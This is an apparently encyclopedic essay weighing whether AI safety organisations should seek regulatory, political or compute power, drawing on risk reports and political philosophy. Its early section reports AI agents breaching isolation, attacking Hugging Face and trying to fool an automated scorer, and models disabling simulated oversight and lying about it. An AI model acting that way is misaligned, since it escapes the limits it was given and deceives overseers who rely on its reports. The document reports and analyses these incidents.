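# Should AI Safety Institutions Seek Power? The Case For, the Risks and the Precedents

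## What counts as a safety institution seeking power?

AI safety institutions are organisations whose stated purpose includes preventing catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the technology. Others test it, fund research into it, campaign about it or make rules for it. Most want changes that they cannot achieve by argument alone, so they seek legal powers, money, computing capacity and allies in government. Critics have been uneasy about this for years. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on Schneier on Security, makes the complaint in its title and treats people worried about far-future dangers and people alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use as rival factions.

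### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. An algorithm adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well on a measure the developers have chosen. The measure only approximates what they want, and even with a good measure the model can learn the wrong lesson. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake hardly matters in a game, but it matters more in a system that can write software, break into computers and recognise when someone is testing it.

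Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The outcome they fear most is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or requires extreme sacrifices. For that to happen, a system would need both the ability to defeat human oversight and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy the system where it could do serious damage. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch problems early. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is uncertain and the harm could be extreme, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

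That evidence has changed, though. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks, and the worrying behaviour appeared mostly in laboratories. In one example, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated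 scorer. Activity declined within days as the agents' runs ended, so this was far short of catastrophe. But the agents had cooperated for days against a real company, by means nobody had authorised, which makes it harder to dismiss such behaviour as something that only happens in laboratories.

People could also do the damage deliberately. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

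Economics offers a familiar argument against leaving AI safety to the market. Much of the harm an AI model might do would fall on strangers, and the company that sells the model does not pay for it. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and countries competing with each other face a similar pressure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories explicitly acknowledged that no single company could afford to slow down alone.

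The best AI systems improve from month to month, while governments take years to pass major laws. Bengio and colleagues give the example of some rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing when the model answers a question, which such a threshold does not measure. Officials also know much less than the companies do about how models were built and what went wrong in the process.

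This doesn't prove that governments will fail. By the time Bengio and colleagues wrote, China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, most of them voluntary. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. An institution that asks for power early is therefore asking everyone else to rely on its judgement when there is the least evidence.

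### Power, authority and leverage

Power is the ability to change what others do or can do, through law, money, computing capacity, a technical lead, information or office. Philosophers often define it more narrowly. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* describes political power as the ability to use threats and offers to get others to act as one wishes, even when they do not want to. The wider definition suits AI better, because a company can change its rivals' choices by releasing a stronger model, without threatening or offering them anything.

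Authority is a recognised right to decide, such as a court or a drug regulator has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) separates de facto authority, which people generally obey because enough of them think it has the right to rule, from normative authority, which actually has that right. It also distinguishes a doctor's diagnosis, which gives a patient a reason to believe something, from a directive such as a speed limit, which gives people a reason to do something whether or not they agree with it. Most technical safety organisations have only the doctor's kind of authority. Much of what critics call power-seeking is the attempt to turn expert standing into the right to give directives.

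Leverage is the means to make others comply without the authority to require it. A funder has it over a group that depends on its grants, and a company has it over researchers who need access to its models. In practice, leverage can be hard to distinguish from authority. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess what the model could do. Although a request is not an order, a company that expects to need a government's goodwill may not feel very free to refuse one.

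### Who seeks power, and of what kind

Frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability, are the richest safety institutions and the hardest to classify, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they are concerned about catastrophe while building the technology that might cause it. Evaluators such as the nonprofit METR examine models and investigate incidents. Governments have their own technical bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to new machines. Regulators, unlike these institutes, can compel compliance.

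Other organisations work through money and persuasion. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen names the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a major player. He also discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the centre for AI journalism where he works, a small example of how far a funder's reach can extend. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and counts Anthropic (2026) among its donors, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

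Sorting institutions by stated purpose creates a broad category that includes some contradictory cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July 2026 that AI development needed pacing, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, places the network in the camp that believes regulation helps established firms and China. The broad category is still the better choice because a narrower one would need somebody to judge who is sincere, which is exactly what the two sides dispute.

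These institutions mostly seek three kinds of power. Regulatory power is the most obvious, since it is the only kind that binds developers who do not want to cooperate. Political power is usually a way to get regulatory power. Campaigners spend money and place staff in government to get laws passed.

Computing capacity, usually called compute, and a technical lead work differently. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, and outsiders cannot repeat the work to check it. OpenAI gave METR the roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits it used to investigate the July attack. An organisation at the frontier sees new dangers first, has work of its own that it can hold back, and is listened to. Many campaigners have asked for a slower pace, but few had a training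 run they could postpone, as Anthropic does. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that in late 2026 the company asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors.

| Kind of power | What it consists of | What it can do | A current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Licences, inspections, the right to halt a model | Bind every developer within a jurisdiction, willing or not | Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities |
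| Compute and technical lead | Chips, data centres, the most capable models and the people who build them | Set the pace, find dangers early, give weight to advice | Linford reports that Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by six weeks |
| Political | Money, staff in government, public campaigns | Change which laws pass and who writes them | Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in all |

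One kind of power can often be used to gain another. Revenue from a leading model can pay for political donations, and a law can protect a technical lead, whether or not it was meant to. An institution that holds only one kind of power may therefore go on to gain others.

### Where influence ends and power begins

Every organisation with a goal needs some influence. A group that publishes a study in the hope that ministers will read it is trying to affect what others do, but it would be silly to call that a grab for power. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term structural power-seeking for regularly acting in ways that increase one's power, whatever the motive. By that standard, growth alone can look suspicious. It is more useful to ask how much power an institution wants, what kind, and to whom it would answer.

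METR is an example of an institution with influence but no power. Its staff and a colleague from another research group spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment, and it kept one modest check on OpenAI, a statement at the top of the report on whether the company had removed anything important. OpenAI had not, apart from what the report flagged. The investigators admitted that concern that companies would stop inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls in editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

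The week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder reported that METR was urging companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. That recommendation is a form of influence. An evaluator would have power if a law gave it the right to enter a company, read the logs and publish its findings. This power would be limited, because the evaluator couldn't forbid anything. The kind of power matters at least as much as the amount, since many people who would never trust METR to halt a model might be happy for it to have these rights.

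Political money is harder to classify. Anthropic says that Public First Action may use its $40 million in gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. That is a real limit, but Public First Action has ties to three political action committees that do support candidates, and Gage records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave their own money to those committees. Taken together, the gifts look more like an effort to change who sits in Congress than a public information campaign. Such efforts are legal and common, and the other side makes them too.

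Public bodies start with an advantage in accountability, because voters can remove the people in charge. But voters can punish a government for misusing its power only if they can find out what it is doing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable AI models and decided not to publish it, which makes misuse of the framework harder for voters to detect. A private company, by contrast, may publish a great deal about its safety policies and still ultimately answer to its owners and directors.

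Arguments about whether AI safety institutions should seek power tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the power is needed, which depends on how large the danger is and whether something weaker, such as publicity or voluntary agreements, would be enough. The second is whether the holder will use the power well, which depends on its competence, its incentives and what happens when its founders leave. The third is whether the holder has a right to the power. Technical evidence can't settle this question, and political philosophers have competing theories of what makes power legitimate.

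These questions can have different answers. A company might be right about the danger and act scrupulously, yet have no better claim than any other firm to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. An elected government might have every right to halt a model but do it clumsily or for the wrong reasons. The most common mistake is for an institution to argue that because somebody must act and it is able to, it has the right to.

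"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of US frontier AI companies, asked Washington to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter asserted a need for these tools but left the authority with governments. However, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. A person could accept everything in the letter about the danger and still want to know how much say the companies will have over the tools meant to restrain them.

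## Can the risk of catastrophe justify taking power?

An institution that seeks power because it fears a catastrophe usually relies on an argument with five premises, though it seldom spells them all out:

1. The stakes are extreme.
2. Existing institutions will not act in time.
3. This power would lower the risk.
4. No milder means would do.
5. This holder would use the power well.

The conclusion is that the holder may take the power. People argue most about the stakes, but the conclusion also depends on premises about the power and its holder, which are often weaker. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

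### Testing the premises

Estimates of the risk vary widely, sometimes even from the same person. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) with anything like current methods. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton once called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species and compares it with electricity and the internet. Nobody has a reliable way to settle this disagreement, but the premise doesn't depend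 on the highest estimate, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be worse than most dangers that governments regulate.

Whether existing institutions are too slow depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that AI could kill everyone but sees no realistic path to it for at least three years. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says its views are independent.) Three years is short in politics, but long enough to try ordinary legislation first. Bensinger and colleagues think the pace of AI has already caught governments and voters unprepared, and events in 2026 partly support this. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the US came from models that companies had not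 yet released, so safeguards on public release would have come too late. But they want policymakers to close that gap, and don't conclude that somebody else must. US officials do sometimes step in, as when they directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. An institution that lobbies against a law also has little basis for citing the lack of one as a reason to take charge.

Whether power lowers the risk depends on the kind of power. Decker argues that a company can afford costly precautions, such as extra monitoring or a delay when something looks dangerous, only if it has a lead and some market power. But the same lead may make its rivals hurry. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the engineer prof serious (2026) warns that laws can backfire too, because rules based on speculative harms can protect established firms and obstruct the experiments people need to understand the risk.

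People can conclude too quickly that milder measures would fail, because they tend to compare taking the power they already want with doing nothing. Other options include publicity, legal liability and rights of inspection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin also suggests building technologies that offset the harms of other technologies. Some mild measures are too weak. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of his company with the oversight of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. This is a good reason to back inspections with penalties, but not to give more power to the company being inspected.

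Karpf also doubts that anyone should rely on an AI company to restrain the AI industry. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei is very worried but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that Amodei would misuse power, and campaigners and ministers have interests of their own, but it does make good intentions poor evidence that he wouldn't. *Notes on dynamism power and virtue*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the temptation to give ultimate power to well-meaning people who answer to nobody "because everyone else seems worse".

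### How much misuse would cancel the benefit

A simple calculation, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on the holder. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1. Suppose the power would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and that misuse of the power, say to end free elections, would cost half as much as a catastrophe. If q is the chance of misuse, the expected gain from taking the power is:

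(0.10 − 0.06) − 0.5q = 0.04 − 0.5q

The gain reaches zero when q is 0.04 ÷ 0.5, or 8%. Above that, taking the power does more harm than good, even though it removes two-fifths of the risk of catastrophe. If misuse would also destroy the safety benefit, the gain becomes 0.04(1 − q) − 0.5q and the limit drops to about 7.4%.

The table gives the highest chance of misuse at which the expected benefit of taking the power still matches the expected harm. In the simpler version, this limit is always the reduction in risk divided by the relative harm of misuse.

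| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | If misuse costs a tenth as much as a catastrophe | If it costs half as much | If it costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| From 10% to 6% | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| From 10% to 2% | 80% | 16% | 8% |

Limited powers are easier to justify because their misuse does limited damage. It might make sense to let a rather unreliable body inspect laboratories, but a body that controlled all AI development would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

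An institution is badly placed to estimate its own chance of misusing power. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Founders know what they intend now, but they know much less about how they would behave with far more power and fewer colleagues able to refuse them. They also have to count misuse by successors, investors, thieves and any government that seizes what they have built. A 1% chance of misuse each year compounds to about 8.6% over nine years, which is already past the limit in the example. The institutions that underestimate this risk are the most likely to go ahead. This is related to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors to decide for all of them.

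The problem gets worse when several rivals reason in the same way. Suppose three companies each put their own chance of misusing power at 5% and each competitor's at 20%. Each will conclude that it should take power, while both its competitors think it far too dangerous to have it. Competition between them may also increase the risk of catastrophe. If it added 3 percentage points, the net reduction in risk from taking power would be 1 point instead of 4, and the highest acceptable chance of misuse would fall to 2%. All three companies would then exceed that limit, even by their own flattering estimates. Yet each might continue because it feared what the others would do if it stopped.

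Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a wartime example of this trap. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead given a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ruling this out would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared Hitler wouldn't wait.

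### Preparing before the danger is visible

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also gives the most developed case for building up power in advance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems among themselves. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly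 harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The threat of prison would deter most people, but the few it didn't deter could destroy many cities. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who started to prepare an attack. He describes one possible system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Where the danger comes from states, as with a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes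 first, he thinks the world would need global governance strong enough to make every state comply.

He doubts that the world could wait for the danger to become obvious before building any of this. International agreements can take decades and a surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He considers building the system early and leaving most of its capabilities unused, but admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

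Critics have questioned the premises. The post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't a given. Bostrom's paper answers both objections. If destroying a city became easy and more than one person in a million would do it, he argues, civilisation could not survive the attacks. He considers halting all invention unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom concedes that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might be over for good. He concludes only that there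 is a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh.

Anyone who wants power over AI should be careful about using this argument. It supports policing acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and training a large AI model is not one of them. AI development looks more like Bostrom's cases in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take destructive risks, and he lists AI as a possible source of such incentives. He thinks better domestic surveillance might even make these cases worse, and that the remedy is an authority that can bind states. The paper therefore gives much more support to treaties and inspectors than to any one company's lead. But Bostrom allows that, as far as the hypothesis goes, a single dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone else, so the hypothesis settles very little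 about who should have the power.

### Emergencies and dirty hands

In the break-even calculation, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. Many moral philosophers reject this. In the ethics of self-defence, a harm must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful option would protect the victim about as well. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes harm to attackers, who have made themselves liable to it, from harm to bystanders. Harm to bystanders is much harder to justify, and most people who would live under an institution's power over AI are bystanders.

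In his 1973 article *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that political leaders must sometimes do wrong. He imagines a leader who believes torture is wrong but orders the torture of a captured rebel, who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but is still guilty of a moral crime. A good leader would recognize this guilt and, ideally, accept punishment. Walzer takes this idea from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which the killers accept their own deaths as punishment for killing. He admits that there is rarely anyone to punish politicians.

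The philosopher Kai Nielsen later objected that a leader who chooses the lesser evil has done nothing wrong, however dreadful the choice feels. Walzer had anticipated this objection and answered that overriding a moral rule does not cancel it, so the person who breaks it still has something to answer for. On Walzer's account, an AI company that misled the public to gain power would owe the public a confession and should expect a penalty, even if its cause was good and the plan worked.

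Walzer set a much higher bar for the gravest acts. In his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues that a government may override even the ban on attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and exceptionally horrifying. He thinks Britain could justify bombing German cities on these grounds while it stood alone against the Nazis with few other ways to fight, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and the danger of defeat had receded. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that point. C. A. J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, objected that the exemption is dangerously elastic and asked why states should have it when other groups do not. In a later lecture, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer defended it as a last resort for leaders whose whole political community faces destruction, and insisted that they remain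 guilty of what they do.

Extinction would be serious enough to meet Walzer's standard. But the danger from AI is harder to call imminent, at least on Decker's timetable, and no company governs a political community. Most of what safety institutions want is far milder than anything Walzer had in mind, and a group doesn't need an emergency to justify lobbying for an inspection law. His standard is relevant to proposals to deceive voters, sabotage a rival's data centre or take control of its computers by force.

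### An argument that fits almost any cause

The most serious general objection to the five-premise argument is that almost anyone can use it. A company that fears Chinese dominance more than rogue AI could say that the stakes are extreme, that Congress is too slow, and that it must therefore race ahead without safety rules. Coup leaders have made much the same argument about saving their countries.

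In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Buterin proposes testing such arguments by asking how hard it would be to abuse the same style of reasoning to defend something the speaker had already decided on for other reasons. He thinks people who offer elaborate justifications for extreme acts are nearly always rationalising, so hunting for the faulty premise can miss the point. One of his examples is Mechanize, the company that sponsored Decker's post, which went from claiming that full automation of the economy is bound to happen eventually to claiming that people should hasten it, which is also the company's business. Buterin is more torn about longtermism, the view that the very long-term future matters enormously. He agrees that it does, but thinks the distance makes it easy to tell an appealing story in which almost any action turns out to be worthwhile.

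The case for taking power to prevent a catastrophe does badly on this test because the promised benefits lie in the future, where nobody can inspect them. Until the decisive moment, an institution that will use its power well also acts much like one that won't. Both raise money, make allies and try to pull ahead of their rivals.

However, an argument that people often abuse can still be sound. Aggressors routinely claim self-defence, but courts still allow the plea and ask for evidence. A safety institution could make its case harder to abuse by stating in advance what would prove its premises wrong, and by letting someone with no stake in the matter judge whether they hold.

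Refusing power can also harm people. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the cut from 10% to 6% in the example would save more than 300 million lives on average, and an institution that refused the power to avoid doing wrong itself would bear some responsibility for the loss. Somebody worse might also take the power instead. Suppose that a rival would do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe and had a 20% chance of misusing the power. Taking the power first would then be at least as good as leaving it to the rival, provided the institution's own chance of misusing it was no higher than 28%. But this argument holds only if somebody is bound to take the power, and Buterin gives a good reason to doubt such claims in AI. He argues that so few companies make most of the progress that if one of them stopped, the whole field would slow down appreciably.

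In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks that fear of doing too much has distorted the debate. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation, and adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident. She also doesn't expect a halt to last extremely long. She likens this worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

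wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, takes the opposite view. Rapid progress depends on a wave of investment, and once investors lose their nerve it will be hard to bring them back, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Yet wolajacy also expects computer chips to go on improving during the slump, which makes it hard to see why "never" should follow from "later". Grace has the better of this exchange, since people can revive a stalled industry and cannot undo an extinction.

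But she compares too much regulation with too little, and the misuse of power is a different danger from either. A law that needlessly slows AI may delay medicines and cost lives, but a later parliament can repeal it, whereas a government that used its control of AI to stay in office might prevent any such repeal. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for powers that the public can take back. She herself objects to making huge sacrifices to keep power in the hands of the present generation, as though later ones could not be trusted to restart AI. By the same reasoning, no safety institution should make its own power over AI permanent.

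## What would make such power legitimate?

Even if the public can take a power back, whoever holds it in the meantime needs some right to it. Philosophers call this right legitimacy, and an institution can have it without being popular. As with authority, having this right is different from being widely believed to have it, and *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is about the right itself. People who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate are usually arguing about the right, so an opinion poll wouldn't settle the matter. A poll showing that most people trust an AI company wouldn't settle whether its power is legitimate either. Public belief still matters in practice, because an institution that most people reject will struggle to get anything done.

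Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none to support. Legitimacy also gives people a reason to comply with decisions they dislike, much as members of a club have a reason to follow its rules because they agreed to them.

Two imagined cases make the theories easier to compare. In one, an elected legislature has set up an agency with the power to halt the training of an AI model if tests on early versions indicate serious danger. The agency orders a company to stop, but the company thinks the agency has misread the tests. In the other, no law applies. A company finishes a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers, keeps it from the public, and lets forty organisations it has chosen use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A hospital asks for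 access and the company refuses.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, sets two conditions. People must do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves, and the matter must be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose people's spouses better than they would, but this gives her no authority over them, because most people have good reason to make that choice themselves.

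Raz compares an authority to an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute give the arbitrator their reasons, then act on the ruling instead of weighing those reasons again. If they reopened the question whenever they disagreed with the ruling, arbitration would be pointless.

The company in the first case already has reason not to cause a catastrophe. The agency may help it act on that reason because the agency sees test results from every developer, including the company's rivals. The agency can also solve a problem that one company's expertise can't. Three companies might each have good reason to stop if the other two stopped, but much less reason to stop alone. An order to all three gives each a stronger reason to stop, so the agency can have authority even over engineers who know more than its staff.

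Raz's account of authority is awkward for an agency that relies only on superior knowledge. Authority can vary from one person to the next, and in his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* he says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. The best AI researchers might claim the same exemption, and many others would claim it because they wrongly believe they are the best.

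The company in the second case might have authority over its forty partners, if they use the model more safely by following its instructions. But it hasn't told the hospital to do anything. Raz's theory is about directives, and it hardly covers power exercised by withholding something. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* objects more broadly that the right to rule depends partly on the morality of the decision procedure. If a legislature and a company had equally good judgement, most people would still see a difference between them, which Raz can explain only by saying that a people sometimes has reason to decide for itself.

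### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) gives the best-known argument against rule by people who know better. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer authority directly from expertise, and calls this the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund argues, it wouldn't follow that a state could legitimately coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

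Under Estlund's test, a justification for power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race should rule others, don't count. But a point of view can qualify without being true, so a reasonable doubt about the experts is enough to block their claim to power even if they are right. People can reasonably doubt the experts on AI because those experts disagree widely about the danger, and many of the people with the most technical knowledge own shares in AI companies.

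In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes very close to assuming the democracy it is supposed to defend. Estlund had argued in the same exchange that he need not show the doubts about experts to be correct, only that reasonable citizens could have them. That helps, but a lot then depends on who counts as reasonable, and *Democratic Authority* leaves the list of disqualified views unfinished at this point in the argument.

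The philosopher Jason Brennan has a stronger reply, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan grants that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule others, just as a nutritionist may not force a healthy diet on anyone. But he argues that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. A defendant shouldn't go to prison on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and by the same reasoning citizens shouldn't have to live under laws chosen by people who know nothing about the subject.

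Brennan's argument is a real problem for anyone who would let an ill-informed legislature decide how to handle superintelligence. But showing that some people are unfit to decide doesn't show who should decide instead, and the argument applies to companies too. It gives at least as much reason to worry about the mistakes OpenAI made before its agents attacked Hugging Face as about a senator who can't explain how a model is trained.

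Daniel Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that people obey experts to make up for their own unreliability, so obedience helps only if it doesn't bring back much the same problem. That condition is hard to meet in AI, because voters who can't judge whether a model is dangerous will also find it hard to judge which of several disagreeing experts to obey.

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a country could replace elections with coin flips. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials do better than chance at finding the truth. Democratic laws bind people in a similar way. The agency could therefore be wrong about the test results and still have the right to halt the run, as long as the procedure behind it tends to produce good decisions and is one that citizens with reasonable doubts can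 accept. The agency can employ as many experts as it likes under a law that those citizens helped to make.

### Rule by the people and for the people

Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) divides democratic legitimacy into two parts, based on Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". Input legitimacy means that decisions come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy means that decisions serve those people's common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation can't. Scharpf also includes in output legitimacy the courts, rights and elections that stop rulers from serving themselves, so good results alone aren't quite enough. Vivien Schmidt has since added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between the preferences and the results.

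The agency does well on input legitimacy, at least at home. It also has a plausible claim to output legitimacy, since competing developers have trouble slowing down voluntarily. Its claim to legitimacy is weaker abroad. Scharpf gives the example of Germany's central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those rates. An order to halt a training run in California might save people in Kenya from a catastrophe or delay a medicine they need, and Kenyans would have had no say in the order.

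The company has no input legitimacy. It could consult people, and Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2025) proposes that the public help write the principles that govern AI models, which companies now mostly write themselves. That would be an improvement, but the company would still be making the decision if it could ignore the answers. Its best argument is about output, namely that it protects everyone by keeping a dangerous model from criminals. But nothing prevents it from filling the forty places with its best customers.

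In a later essay on the euro crisis, *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* (2013), Scharpf gives output priority because he thinks only the common good and justice can excuse coercion. But he also denies that German voters could authorise their ministers to impose heavy sacrifices on the Portuguese. A company's board has a much weaker claim than an elected minister to impose sacrifices on strangers, so giving output priority does little to help the company's case.

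### A standard that outsiders can check

Buchanan and Keohane developed their standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set rules across borders without a world electorate. Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. Neither version is about AI companies, but their situation is similar enough for the criteria to be useful.

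| Criterion | The agency that halts a run | The company that chooses users |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights | Has it at home; would need other states' agreement to bind developers abroad | Has none; the law merely leaves it free to choose |
| Minimal moral acceptability: no persistent violation of basic human rights | Passes easily | Passes unless, say, it knowingly supplies a government that uses the model to hunt dissidents |
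| Comparative benefit: does better than any feasible alternative | Passes if it catches dangers that companies miss | Passes only while no public body could manage access as well |
| Integrity: conduct matches stated procedures and goals | Fails if it spares firms with friends in government | Fails if profitable customers get in ahead of the hospital |
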